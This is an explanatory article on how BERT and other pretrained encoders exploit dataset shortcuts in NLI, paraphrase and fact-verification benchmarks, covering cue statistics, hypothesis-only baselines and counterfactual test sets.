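# Dataset shortcuts in BERT and other pretrained transformers, and what anti-biased test sets reveal

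## BERT, the language tasks and the standard test score

BERT is a neural network for processing text that Google released in 2018. It is a transformer, a type of network that computes a representation of each word from the words around it. Google's researchers first trained it on a large body of ordinary text, a stage known as pretraining. Other people could then adapt it to their own tasks with labelled examples. BERT set new records on eleven language tasks, and for several years adapting BERT or a related model was the usual way to build a system that sorts texts into categories.

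A high score on such a task does not show how the model gets its answers. A *cue* is a surface feature of the input, such as the word "not", that happens to go with one label in a dataset. The *intended rule* is the method of answering that the task's designers meant to test. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a cue in place of the intended rule, and it works only while the cue predicts the label. Researchers look for shortcuts with *anti-biased test sets*, in which a known cue no longer predicts the label or predicts the wrong one, and measure how much accuracy the model loses. In 2019, BERT's 77% on a test of argument comprehension was found to depend on words like "not". The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* compared the model to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its handler's involuntary signals.

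### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining needs no labels. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000). The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network has to predict them from the rest of the passage, on both the left and the right. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a blank marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves it alone 10% of the time. Blanks never occur when people later use the model, so this mixture makes the network compute a useful vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its context, not only for the blanks.

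In BERT's second pretraining task, the network received two stretches of text and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the source, as it did in half of the pairs. The network made this prediction from the vector of a special token at the start of every input. That vector serves as a summary of the whole input, although Devlin and colleagues note that it is not a meaningful sentence representation until fine-tuning.

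Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained network on labelled examples of one task. For a task about two sentences, the program joins them into one input with a separator between them, so that each token in one sentence can draw on each token in the other. A single new layer then sits on top of the summary vector. If C is the summary vector and W is a matrix with one row of weights per label, the model's probabilities for the labels are

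p = softmax(CWᵀ),

where softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The loss on an example is −log p(correct label), which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Training lowers this loss by adjusting W and all of the pretrained weights together. In the smaller of the two published versions, BERT-base, C has 768 entries and the network has 110 million weights. A task with three labels therefore adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 new ones. Devlin and colleagues went through the training data three times for tasks of this kind, and any of their results takes at most an hour to reproduce on one of Google's specialised processors.

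The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so a network that reaches that probability by a shortcut gets the same loss as one that uses the intended rule.

### Three tasks

Most research on shortcuts in BERT uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with about 570,000 sentence pairs. They showed photo captions to some 2,500 online workers and asked for three new sentences per caption, one for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as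 neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

Captions are short and fairly simple sentences. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Their dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. In one pair labelled a contradiction, the premise is "Met my first girlfriend that way" and the hypothesis is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later".

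Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. The usual dataset is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), drawn from the question-and-answer site Quora. To invent an example, "How can an adult learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming as a grown-up?" would count as equivalent, while "How do I get from Paris to Rome?" and "How do I get from Rome to Paris?" would not. QQP and MNLI are both part of GLUE, a collection of nine tasks with a public leaderboard. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the collection, which became the standard measure of models like BERT.

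In fact verification, a system decides whether evidence supports a claim. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, and then label each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For instance, the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". In the full task, a system must first find the evidence. The remaining step has the same form as NLI, in which a model takes two texts and outputs one label.

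### Chance and majority baselines

An accuracy figure means little without knowing what a model could score without reading the input. Chance is the expected score of uniform random guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels and 50% with two. The majority baseline is the score from always giving the most common label. On SNLI and MNLI the two are nearly equal, because the workers had to write one sentence for each label. Williams and colleagues put the majority baseline at 34.3% for SNLI and 36.5% for MNLI's main test set. On QQP, 63% of the pairs are not equivalent, so a model that always answers "different" scores well above 50% on data with that balance.

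The baseline also changes with the scoring. When Bowman and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral into a single label, "not entailment", the majority baseline on SNLI rose to 66%. In FEVER, about 55% of the training claims are supported but the test set is balanced, so a model that always answers "supported" scores about 55% on the training set and 33% on the test set.

### Successors and present-day models

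The larger version of BERT scored 86.7% on MNLI, against a baseline of 36.5%, and its successors soon did better. RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) keeps BERT's design but changes the training. It trains for longer, uses 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, picks new blanks each time a passage is repeated, and drops the next-sentence task. DeBERTa (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives each token one vector for its content and another for its position, where BERT adds the two together. On MNLI's development set (held-out examples with public labels), the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored 86.6%, 90.2% and 91.1%. A later version, DeBERTa-v3, learns by spotting which words another network has replaced with plausible substitutes (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

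These models are all encoders, which means that each token's representation can depend on the tokens on both sides of it, and the output is a set of vectors rather than text. Today's chatbots mostly use decoders, in which a token's representation depends only on the tokens before it (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Encoders are still widely used, and Weller, Ricci and colleagues counted 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025 (*Seq vs Seq*, 2025). They also trained encoders and decoders on identical data and found that an encoder with 400 million weights beat a decoder with a billion weights on MNLI, even after they gave the decoder extra training as an encoder.

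How people use the two kinds of model matters more for the study of shortcuts. Testers rarely fine-tune a generative model for NLI. They describe the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, and take the answer with the highest probability. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that Llama and Mistral models did poorly on most NLI datasets without solved examples and much better with even one. By November 2026 the best open models no longer needed solved examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, report 88.9% on MNLI for Qwen3.8-27B and 89.3% for OLMo 3 32B, compared with 87.8% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a far smaller model from 2019. The older GPT-4o scored 81.5%. A model not fine-tuned on MNLI must have learned any cue it uses in some other way, so results on BERT do not necessarily apply to it.

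### Why the standard test cannot separate the two rules

Nearly all of these scores come from an *original test set*, a set of held-out examples that the dataset's makers collected in the same way as the training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) call success on such examples in-distribution generalisation, because the examples come from the same distribution as the training set. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on examples from a different distribution. Standard test sets in language processing measure only in-distribution generalisation.

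Suppose that in a large collection 80% of the hypotheses containing "not" are contradictions. If the makers split the collection at random, the figure will be close to 80% in both the training and test sets. The same holds for every regularity in the data, whether or not it is relevant to the task. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) treats this as the reason why held-out scores are a fair estimate of generalisation. For the same reason, the scores don't show whether a model relies on shortcuts.

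Each SNLI caption, MNLI premise and Wikipedia page behind a FEVER claim appears in only one part of its dataset's split. This precaution stops a model from benefiting from a premise it remembers, but it doesn't remove writing habits from the hypotheses, which one pool of workers wrote under one set of instructions. Thorne and colleagues, for example, found that most of their annotators had trouble negating a claim except by adding "not". *A Survey of Parameters Associated with the Quality of Benchmarks in NLP* (2022) describes earlier work in which models failed to generalise to test examples from annotators who had written none of the training data.

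MNLI also has a second, "mismatched" test set, drawn from five genres that are absent from the training data. BERT's larger version scored 85.9% on it, only 0.8 points less than on the matched genres. The small drop could mean that the model had learned something general about inference, but it could also mean that the model relied on cues in the phrasing of the hypotheses. Such cues would carry over to the new genres, because the same kind of worker wrote those hypotheses for the same task.

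Ten invented pairs illustrate the problem. For simplicity, they have only two labels, "contradiction" and "no contradiction", with five pairs each, so chance and the majority baseline are both 50%. The shortcut is to answer "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not", and "no contradiction" otherwise.

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The children are swimming in the lake. | The children are not in the water. | contradiction | contradiction |
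| 2 | The shop opened at nine. | The shop did not open. | contradiction | contradiction |
| 3 | Maria sold her car last week. | Maria has not sold her car. | contradiction | contradiction |
| 4 | Every seat on the train is taken. | Two seats are not taken. | contradiction | contradiction |
| 5 | The man is asleep on the sofa. | The man is running a race. | contradiction | **no contradiction** |
| 6 | A dog is chasing a ball. | An animal is chasing something. | no contradiction | no contradiction |
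| 7 | The committee met on Tuesday and Thursday. | The committee met on Tuesday. | no contradiction | no contradiction |
| 8 | A woman is reading a letter. | The letter brought good news. | no contradiction | no contradiction |
| 9 | Two boys are playing chess. | The boys are brothers. | no contradiction | no contradiction |
| 10 | The bridge is closed to all traffic. | Cars may not cross the bridge. | no contradiction | **contradiction** |

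The shortcut gets eight of the ten right without using the premise. In a large dataset with the same proportions, it would score about 80% on both the training and test sets. With 10,000 test pairs, sampling error would rarely move the test score by more than one percentage point. A model that applied the intended rule imperfectly, with errors scattered over a fifth of the pairs, would also score 80%. The two models would get different pairs wrong, but a single accuracy figure does not show this difference.

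We could learn a little more from a higher score. The shortcut fails only on *counterexamples*, pairs like 5 and 10 whose correct label contradicts the cue, and these make up 20% of the collection. A model with 95% accuracy must get at least three quarters of them right, because the other pairs can contribute at most 80 of the 95 points. A model with 84% accuracy must get at least one fifth of them right. But these scores rule out only a model that uses this one cue and nothing else. Real datasets have many cues, and a model could use one cue to get some of the counterexamples to another right.

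The problem also occurs in real datasets such as SNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a model trained on the hypotheses alone scores 57.7% on SNLI, where chance is 33.3%. The model cannot apply the intended rule because it never receives the premise. The extra 24 points must therefore come from cues that the training and test sets share. This score does not measure *reliance*, which is whether a model that does receive the premise depends on those cues.

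Performance can drop sharply when the cue goes away. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to detect fake news in Urdu, using a collection in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. On a random fifth of that collection held back for testing, the model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.929. On a second collection, where both kinds of article ran to about 165 words, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles as fake. Only half of them were, so its accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. The two collections differ in topic as well as length, but a rule of "long means fake" would also label nearly everything in the second collection as fake, and the first test could not have exposed such a rule because its fake articles were usually longer.

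## Which patterns in a text dataset count as shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions such as real-world use. One example would be classifying long texts as fake in Haroon's Urdu news data.

To count as a shortcut in a labelled text dataset, a rule based on a cue must meet two conditions. It must score above chance on that dataset, and it must do no better than chance on other data where the intended rule still gives the right answers but the cue is no longer associated with any label. The second condition distinguishes a shortcut from an imperfect version of the intended rule, which would make about as many mistakes on both kinds of data. The definition applies to rules that use a word, not to the word itself.

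Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three claims about a cue. The first is that the cue is correlated with a label, which anyone can check by counting. The second is that the cue is enough for a good score, which depends on how many examples contain it and how reliable it is. The third is that a particular trained model uses the cue, which counting in the dataset cannot settle.

A pattern can correlate perfectly with a label and still add little to accuracy. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 340 occurrences of the word pair "nobody has" in SNLI's training data, all of them in contradictions. But SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs, so a rule that answered "contradiction" for these 340 and guessed at the rest would beat pure guessing by only 0.04 percentage points. The counts also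 don't show whether a model fine-tuned on SNLI has learned the pattern.

### Measuring the correlation

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, proposed three simple measures for the argument task on which BERT scored 77%. Each item in that task has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants (unstated assumptions that could link the reason to the claim), and the system has to pick the right warrant. For a cue k in a dataset of n items, the measures are:

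- applicability, α = the number of items in which k appears in exactly one of the two candidates
- productivity, π = the share of those items in which the candidate containing k is the correct one
- coverage, ξ = α / n

With m possible answers, a cue helps whenever its productivity π is greater than 1/m. If the cue has coverage ξ, a rule that follows it where it applies and guesses at random elsewhere scores ξπ + (1 − ξ)/m. In the argument data, "not" has a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64, so this rule would score about 57%.

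The same measures work for NLI, except that a cue applies wherever it appears, because each item has only one hypothesis. In the ten invented pairs of the previous section, "not" appears in five hypotheses, and four of those are contradictions. Its applicability is therefore 5, its coverage is 0.5, and its productivity is 0.8, compared with a chance level of 0.5.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used an older measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word w and a label l occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

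PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l)) ] = log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about the label. For "not" and "contradiction" in the ten pairs, the PMI is ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47.

In a dataset with equally common labels, p(l) is the same for every label, and a ranking by PMI is simply a ranking by p(l | w). A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, then ties for first place. Researchers dealt with this by setting arbitrary cutoffs for rare words. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the cutoffs with a significance test. If the word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have the label, then

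z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share to expect if the word carries no information, which is 1/2 with two equally common labels and 1/3 in SNLI. For "not" in the ten pairs, z = (0.8 − 0.5) / √(0.25/5) = 1.3, which could easily be luck. In 10,000 pairs with the same proportions, n would be 5,000 and z would be 42. Productivity, coverage and PMI would not change at all.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary and corrected for running so many tests at once, which raised the z threshold to about 5. The table below shows the formulas' results for some of the word pairs that Román Jaimes counted.

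| Word pair | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody has | 340 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 26 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 68 |
| in the | 33,127 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 33 |
| man is | 56,721 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 13 |

"Nobody has" ranks first by PMI but below "in the" by the z-statistic. Even "man is" easily passes the significance threshold, although it barely changes the label odds. The z-statistic measures how sure we can be that a correlation exists, and in a dataset as large as SNLI we can be sure of even very weak correlations. It also treats every occurrence as independent, but SNLI's roughly 2,500 workers wrote more than 200 hypotheses each on average, and one worker can use a favorite phrase many times. The z-values therefore somewhat overstate the evidence.

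Gardner and colleagues found some evidence that models learn even weak correlations between words and labels. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it inputs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-values to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Many of these words are common and only slightly skewed toward the label, such as "for" and "to", which have the highest z-values for neutral. The difference for entailment was only 2.2 points in a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. One-word inputs are unlike real NLI examples, however, and Gardner and colleagues warn that a model may treat the same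 words differently in a full sentence.

### Whether any single word should predict the label

A strong correlation can be legitimate. Few people would call a set of film reviews flawed because "excellent" is more common in the favourable ones. Gardner and colleagues start from a stricter premise, that no single feature should carry any information about the label in a task meant to test language understanding. Formally, p(y | xᵢ) should be uniform over the labels y for every feature xᵢ, where the features are usually words. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

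Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing" in film reviews. A competent reader knows that the word also occurs in negated, metaphorical and sarcastic sentences, and would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that someone who just wants to sort real reviews should exploit the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews. They object to using such data to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment, because a model could do well without combining the meanings of any two words.

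If the premise is right, correlations with single words come from the way people make datasets. Gardner and colleagues model this with one number. Suppose a writer thinks of sentences in which some word is equally common under two labels, but discards a fraction r of those in which it occurs with the second label. For every sentence with the first label, 1 − r sentences with the second survive, and the share with the first label becomes

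p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This share is 0.5 when r is 0 and rises to 1 as r approaches 1. The 80% in the ten invented pairs corresponds to r = 0.75, which means the writer discards three out of four non-contradictions containing "not". Collecting more sentences from the same writer does not change p but makes the deviation easier to detect, so larger datasets have more statistically significant cues.

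Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the premise groups together very different kinds of correlations. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza. Then both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive sentiment in "the pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" keeps the sentence positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, and much harder to imagine reviewers for whom "amazing" is an insult.

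Eisenstein makes this point precise with a small artificial grammar, in which each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The verb and adjective together determine the sentiment. Suppose that 90% of the positive sentences say that something "was great" and 10% that it "wasn't disappointing", while 90% of the negative ones say "was disappointing" and 10% "wasn't great". Then "great" predicts positive sentiment with 90% accuracy. "Wasn't" occurs in a tenth of each class, so it doesn't predict the label, yet switching between "was" and "wasn't" reverses the sentiment of any of these sentences. Some words, such as "pizza", predict the label without affecting it, while "wasn't" does the reverse. For every word in the grammar to be uninformative, writers would have to negate exactly half of their sentences under both labels and mention each subject equally often under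 both. Real text will almost never meet these conditions. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify the harmful correlations without some knowledge of what should change the answer in a given task.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing single words does not remove every shortcut. A training set might contain four phrases: "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each word appears once under each label, so the set satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model could still memorise the four word pairs without learning what "not" does, and would then get "not very good" wrong. The argument against single words therefore applies equally to pairs, triples and longer combinations. But a dataset balanced for every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, leaves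 a model nothing to learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think some of these correlations are worth learning. Writers leave most context unstated, so readers have to fill it in with default assumptions, for example that a person who receives a gift is happy about it. A model that has learned this default will sometimes be wrong, but it will do better than one with no default.

### Necessary and sufficient features

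Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer the most useful way out of this dispute. They set aside how often a feature and a label occur together, and look at what would happen to the correct label if someone edited the text. They borrow two quantities from the theory of causation. For a feature w and a label y,

- probability of necessity, PN = P(replacing w changes the label | the text contains w and has label y)
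- probability of sufficiency, PS = P(adding w makes the label y | the text lacks w and has another label)

The replacement is a random alternative that fits the context. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, so a feature is spurious to some degree unless it guarantees the label. They divide spurious features into two groups. Irrelevant features, such as the name of a film's director in sentiment analysis, have a low PN and a low PS. Necessary features have a high PN and a low PS, so the correct label depends on them but also on the rest of the text.

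The ten invented pairs show how to classify "not". Four of them are contradictions with "not" in the hypothesis. Removing the word from any of these, as in changing "The shop did not open" to "The shop did open", removes the contradiction, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1 in this tiny sample. Four other pairs have no "not" and are not contradictions. Adding the word turns two of them into contradictions, including the one about the committee, whose premise says it meets on Tuesday and Thursday. The other two remain non-contradictions, because a premise about two boys playing chess doesn't establish whether they are brothers. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is therefore 0.5. In general, negating a hypothesis that the premise entails produces a contradiction, while negating a neutral hypothesis usually produces another neutral one.

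A model that ignored "not" would be bad at inference. Joshi and colleagues likewise say that an ideal reader has to use the word but must not use it alone. How much the word matters also depends on context. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis has her angrily remarking "This will not work!", the contradiction comes from "angrily" rather than "not".

The word "excellent" has similar values in sentiment analysis. Replacing it in "an excellent film" with another adjective that fits, such as "dull" or "long", often removes the praise, so PN is fairly high. Adding it to a hostile review, as in "even an excellent cast cannot save this film", leaves the review hostile, so PS is well below 1. Under Gardner and colleagues' premise, the correlation between "excellent" and praise is as spurious as the one between "not" and contradiction. The rule "positive whenever 'excellent'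 appears" is also a shortcut under the definition at the start of this section, since it would fail on a collection in which half of the uses were negated or ironic.

The negation shortcut would fail sooner than the "excellent" shortcut. The link between "excellent" and praise comes mostly from the word's meaning, so it should hold in almost any collection of real reviews. The link between negation and contradiction depends much more on how people built the dataset. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. A developer could reasonably accept the first shortcut in a review-sorting program, but not the second in an inference system.

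Joshi and colleagues also checked whether the division matters in a trained network. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data in which a feature no longer correlated with any label, then removed the feature from the network's representations step by step until a simple classifier had trouble detecting it. They measured accuracy on examples whose label went against the usual pattern. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which has a high PN because changing a shared word usually changes the label. It changed little when they removed a pair of exclamation marks that they had planted in MNLI. Training a model to ignore every cue would therefore hurt its accuracy wherever the cue is part of the intended rule.

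### How writers create cues

Most of the cues in SNLI come from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses, whose instructions did not reward inventiveness. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists the most frequent words that indicate each label. Of the ten for contradiction, three are about sleep ("sleeping", "asleep", "sleeps") and four are about absence ("nobody", "no", "alone", "empty"). SNLI's captions come from the photo site Flickr and mostly describe people doing things, so the quickest way to contradict one is to write that the person is asleep or that nobody is there.

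For entailment, workers wrote something certainly true by making the caption vaguer. In an example from Román Jaimes, "A dog runs in a field" becomes "An animal is outside". Words like "animal" and "outside" therefore come to signal entailment. For neutral, workers wrote something that might be true by adding a detail the caption leaves open, often a purpose or a feeling. Given a caption about a man doing tricks on a dirt bike, one worker wrote that he was practising for a BMX competition. Accordingly, Poliak and colleagues' list of words for neutral includes "because", "competition", "win" and "birthday". Gururangan and colleagues called such cues *annotation artifacts*.

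Cues also arise when nobody is asked to write hypotheses. Poliak and colleagues examined the FN+ dataset, in which a program had swapped single words for supposed paraphrases and people had judged the results. Bad swaps tend to produce bad English, as when "That is the way the system works" becomes "That is the road the system works". A model that saw only the altered sentences did well on the non-entailments. Among examples it labelled correctly, only 20% of 50 non-entailments were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 entailments. The cue was probably bad grammar, which a list of words would not have revealed. Haroon's length cue arose because the genuine articles were mostly short agency dispatches, while the fake ones came from sites that publish long opinion pieces.

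Hypotheses written by language models contain stronger shortcuts than those written by crowd workers, at least with the models of a few years ago. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 72% on SNLI's own hypotheses and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written ones. The generated text is very repetitive. For example, GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, nearly always in contradictions.

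Some patterns in the model-generated hypotheses seem to come directly from the instructions. SNLI's example of an entailment begins with "There", and in Mistral's data 99% of the 16,707 hypotheses with a capitalised "There" are entailments. Other patterns resemble those in the crowdworkers' hypotheses. A BERT model trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new human ones, so GPT-4's must reveal the labels in many of the same ways, but more consistently. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the generated text unfiltered, whereas most published datasets of this kind go through some filtering.

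### Testing a dataset with part of the input

Lists of words cannot show how well all the cues in a dataset together predict the label. To measure this, researchers train a *partial-input baseline*, a model that never receives a necessary part of the input. In NLI this is usually a hypothesis-only model, like the one in the previous section, and researchers compare its accuracy with the majority baseline.

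In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues both trained models on the hypothesis alone, using models that predate BERT. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and their model beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label, on six. The largest gain was on SNLI, where the model scored 69.0% against the baseline's 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 55.5% against 35.5%, so MNLI's more varied premises seem to have reduced the problem without removing it. On several datasets built without asking people to write hypotheses, the model did no better than the baseline.

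Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) repeated the test on SNLI with BERT in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did the same with RoBERTa in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In December 2025, Román Jaimes used ELECTRA-Small, a small encoder that takes little compute to train.

| Model trained on SNLI | Hypothesis only | Both sentences |
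|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | |
| InferSent, a pre-BERT network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | |
| BERT (Feng and colleagues) | 70.1% | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa-base (Srikanth and Rudinger) | 70% | 91% |
| ELECTRA-Small (Román Jaimes) | 61.6% | 89.4% |

The hypothesis-only scores differ by more than eight points on the same dataset. Each score is a lower limit on the accuracy that the cues alone make possible, because a better model or longer training might learn more of them.

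These scores do not distinguish bad cues from knowledge about the world. In SPR, one of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, anyone can judge hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" without a premise. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on SPR, while the best published system that read both the premise and the hypothesis scored 80.6%. This makes SPR a poor test of inference, but what the model learned about experts and campaigns is also true outside the dataset.

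Subtracting one column from the other doesn't show how much of the full model's accuracy comes from cues, because the columns describe two separately trained models. Román Jaimes comes close to this subtraction in arguing that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% likely rests on spurious correlations. But ELECTRA-Small with both sentences could be using the premise even on pairs that the hypothesis-only model gets right from cues. Something in the premise is probably helping the full model, though it need not be the intended rule. The hypothesis-only model gets 38.4% of the pairs wrong and the full model only 10.6%, so at least 27.8% of all pairs must be ones that the full model gets right and the hypothesis-only model gets wrong, which is nearly three quarters of the hypothesis-only model's errors.

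### A low score does not clear the dataset

Feng and colleagues built two artificial versions of SNLI to show how a model given only part of the input can miss a shortcut. In one, they made three copies of every pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can only guess, because the hypothesis no longer carries any information about the label, while a model with both inputs can score 100% by reading the premise. A premise-only baseline would reveal this shortcut, so their other version encodes the label across both sentences, with one of three code words (A, C or E) in the premise and one of three others (B, D or F) in the hypothesis.

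| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every code word occurs equally often with every label, so neither sentence alone helps predict the label, but the two code words together determine it. Both partial-input baselines would score at chance, even though a lookup table with nine entries can solve the dataset.

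Milder versions of this exist in the real SNLI. Feng and colleagues gave their hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. It solved 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". People would see no contradiction between the two, but the training set has many captions of children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses in which a child is crying, and the model correctly answered "contradiction". The extra word is arguably not pure noise, since children who face a camera usually do smile, but using it is still far from reading the premise.

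Researchers have often treated low partial-input scores as proof that a dataset is sound, and some dataset makers have used partial-input models to filter out easy examples. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers selected incorrect options that an ensemble of such models would struggle to tell from the correct one. BERT, which receives the full input, solved it easily soon afterwards.

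### A high score does not convict the model

A high partial-input score doesn't show that models trained on the full input ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a student learning from exercises that happen to give the answers away. A student who sees only half of each exercise has to rely on the giveaways, but one who sees the whole exercise may still learn to do it properly.

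They tested this on SNLI pairs that a RoBERTa model without the premise, or a simple word-counting model, had labelled correctly, since these pairs are the most likely to contain strong cues. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote its premise to change the correct label. For example, one hypothesis describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks an ox through a green field, contradicts the hypothesis. The new premise, in which the ox carries her across the Sahara, entails it. A model that used only cues in the hypothesis would keep its old answer and get nearly all of the new pairs wrong. They wrote 300 such pairs, 50 for each possible change of label, and another 300 for a related task about evidence that strengthens or weakens a hypothesis.

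RoBERTa, fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI with both sentences as input, correctly labeled between 76% and 90% of the new pairs for five of the six label changes. A word-counting model given both sentences labeled 16% correctly overall. On the related task, RoBERTa scored about 75% in both directions. The premise therefore clearly influenced RoBERTa's answers, even where the hypothesis alone was enough to guess the original label.

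The cues still had some influence. RoBERTa averaged 73% across the six changes, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, and scored only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Hypotheses written as neutral often contain the added purposes and feelings described above, and RoBERTa may have often failed to label them as entailed even when the new premise stated those details outright. The 42% figure is rough because each change had only 50 pairs, and some of the edited premises may be harder to interpret. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", meaning that they show a model might be ignoring the premise but cannot show that it is.

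Their result comes from one model and two closely related datasets. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, extended the question to ten datasets and four tasks by replacing part of an input with part of a randomly chosen example. They found that some full-input models do rely on part of the input, and that the degree of reliance depended mainly on the dataset.

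## How fine-tuned BERT comes to depend on a cue

Fine-tuning lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A feature gains influence if relying on it a little more lowers the loss, and it gains influence quickly if this is true for many examples.

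A toy classifier with two labels shows which properties matter. It multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a label by the sign of the total. Suppose a feature occurs in a share c of the examples, points to the correct label in a share ρ of those, and has size b in the classifier's input. All weights start at zero, so each label starts with a probability of 1/2. After one step of size η, the feature shifts the score of every example that contains it by

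½ η × c × (2ρ − 1) × b².

A feature therefore gains influence faster if it is frequent, predictive and large. Size increases influence in two ways, because a larger feature gets a larger weight and the model then multiplies that weight by a larger value. In BERT, size roughly corresponds to how clearly the feature appears in the pretrained vectors.

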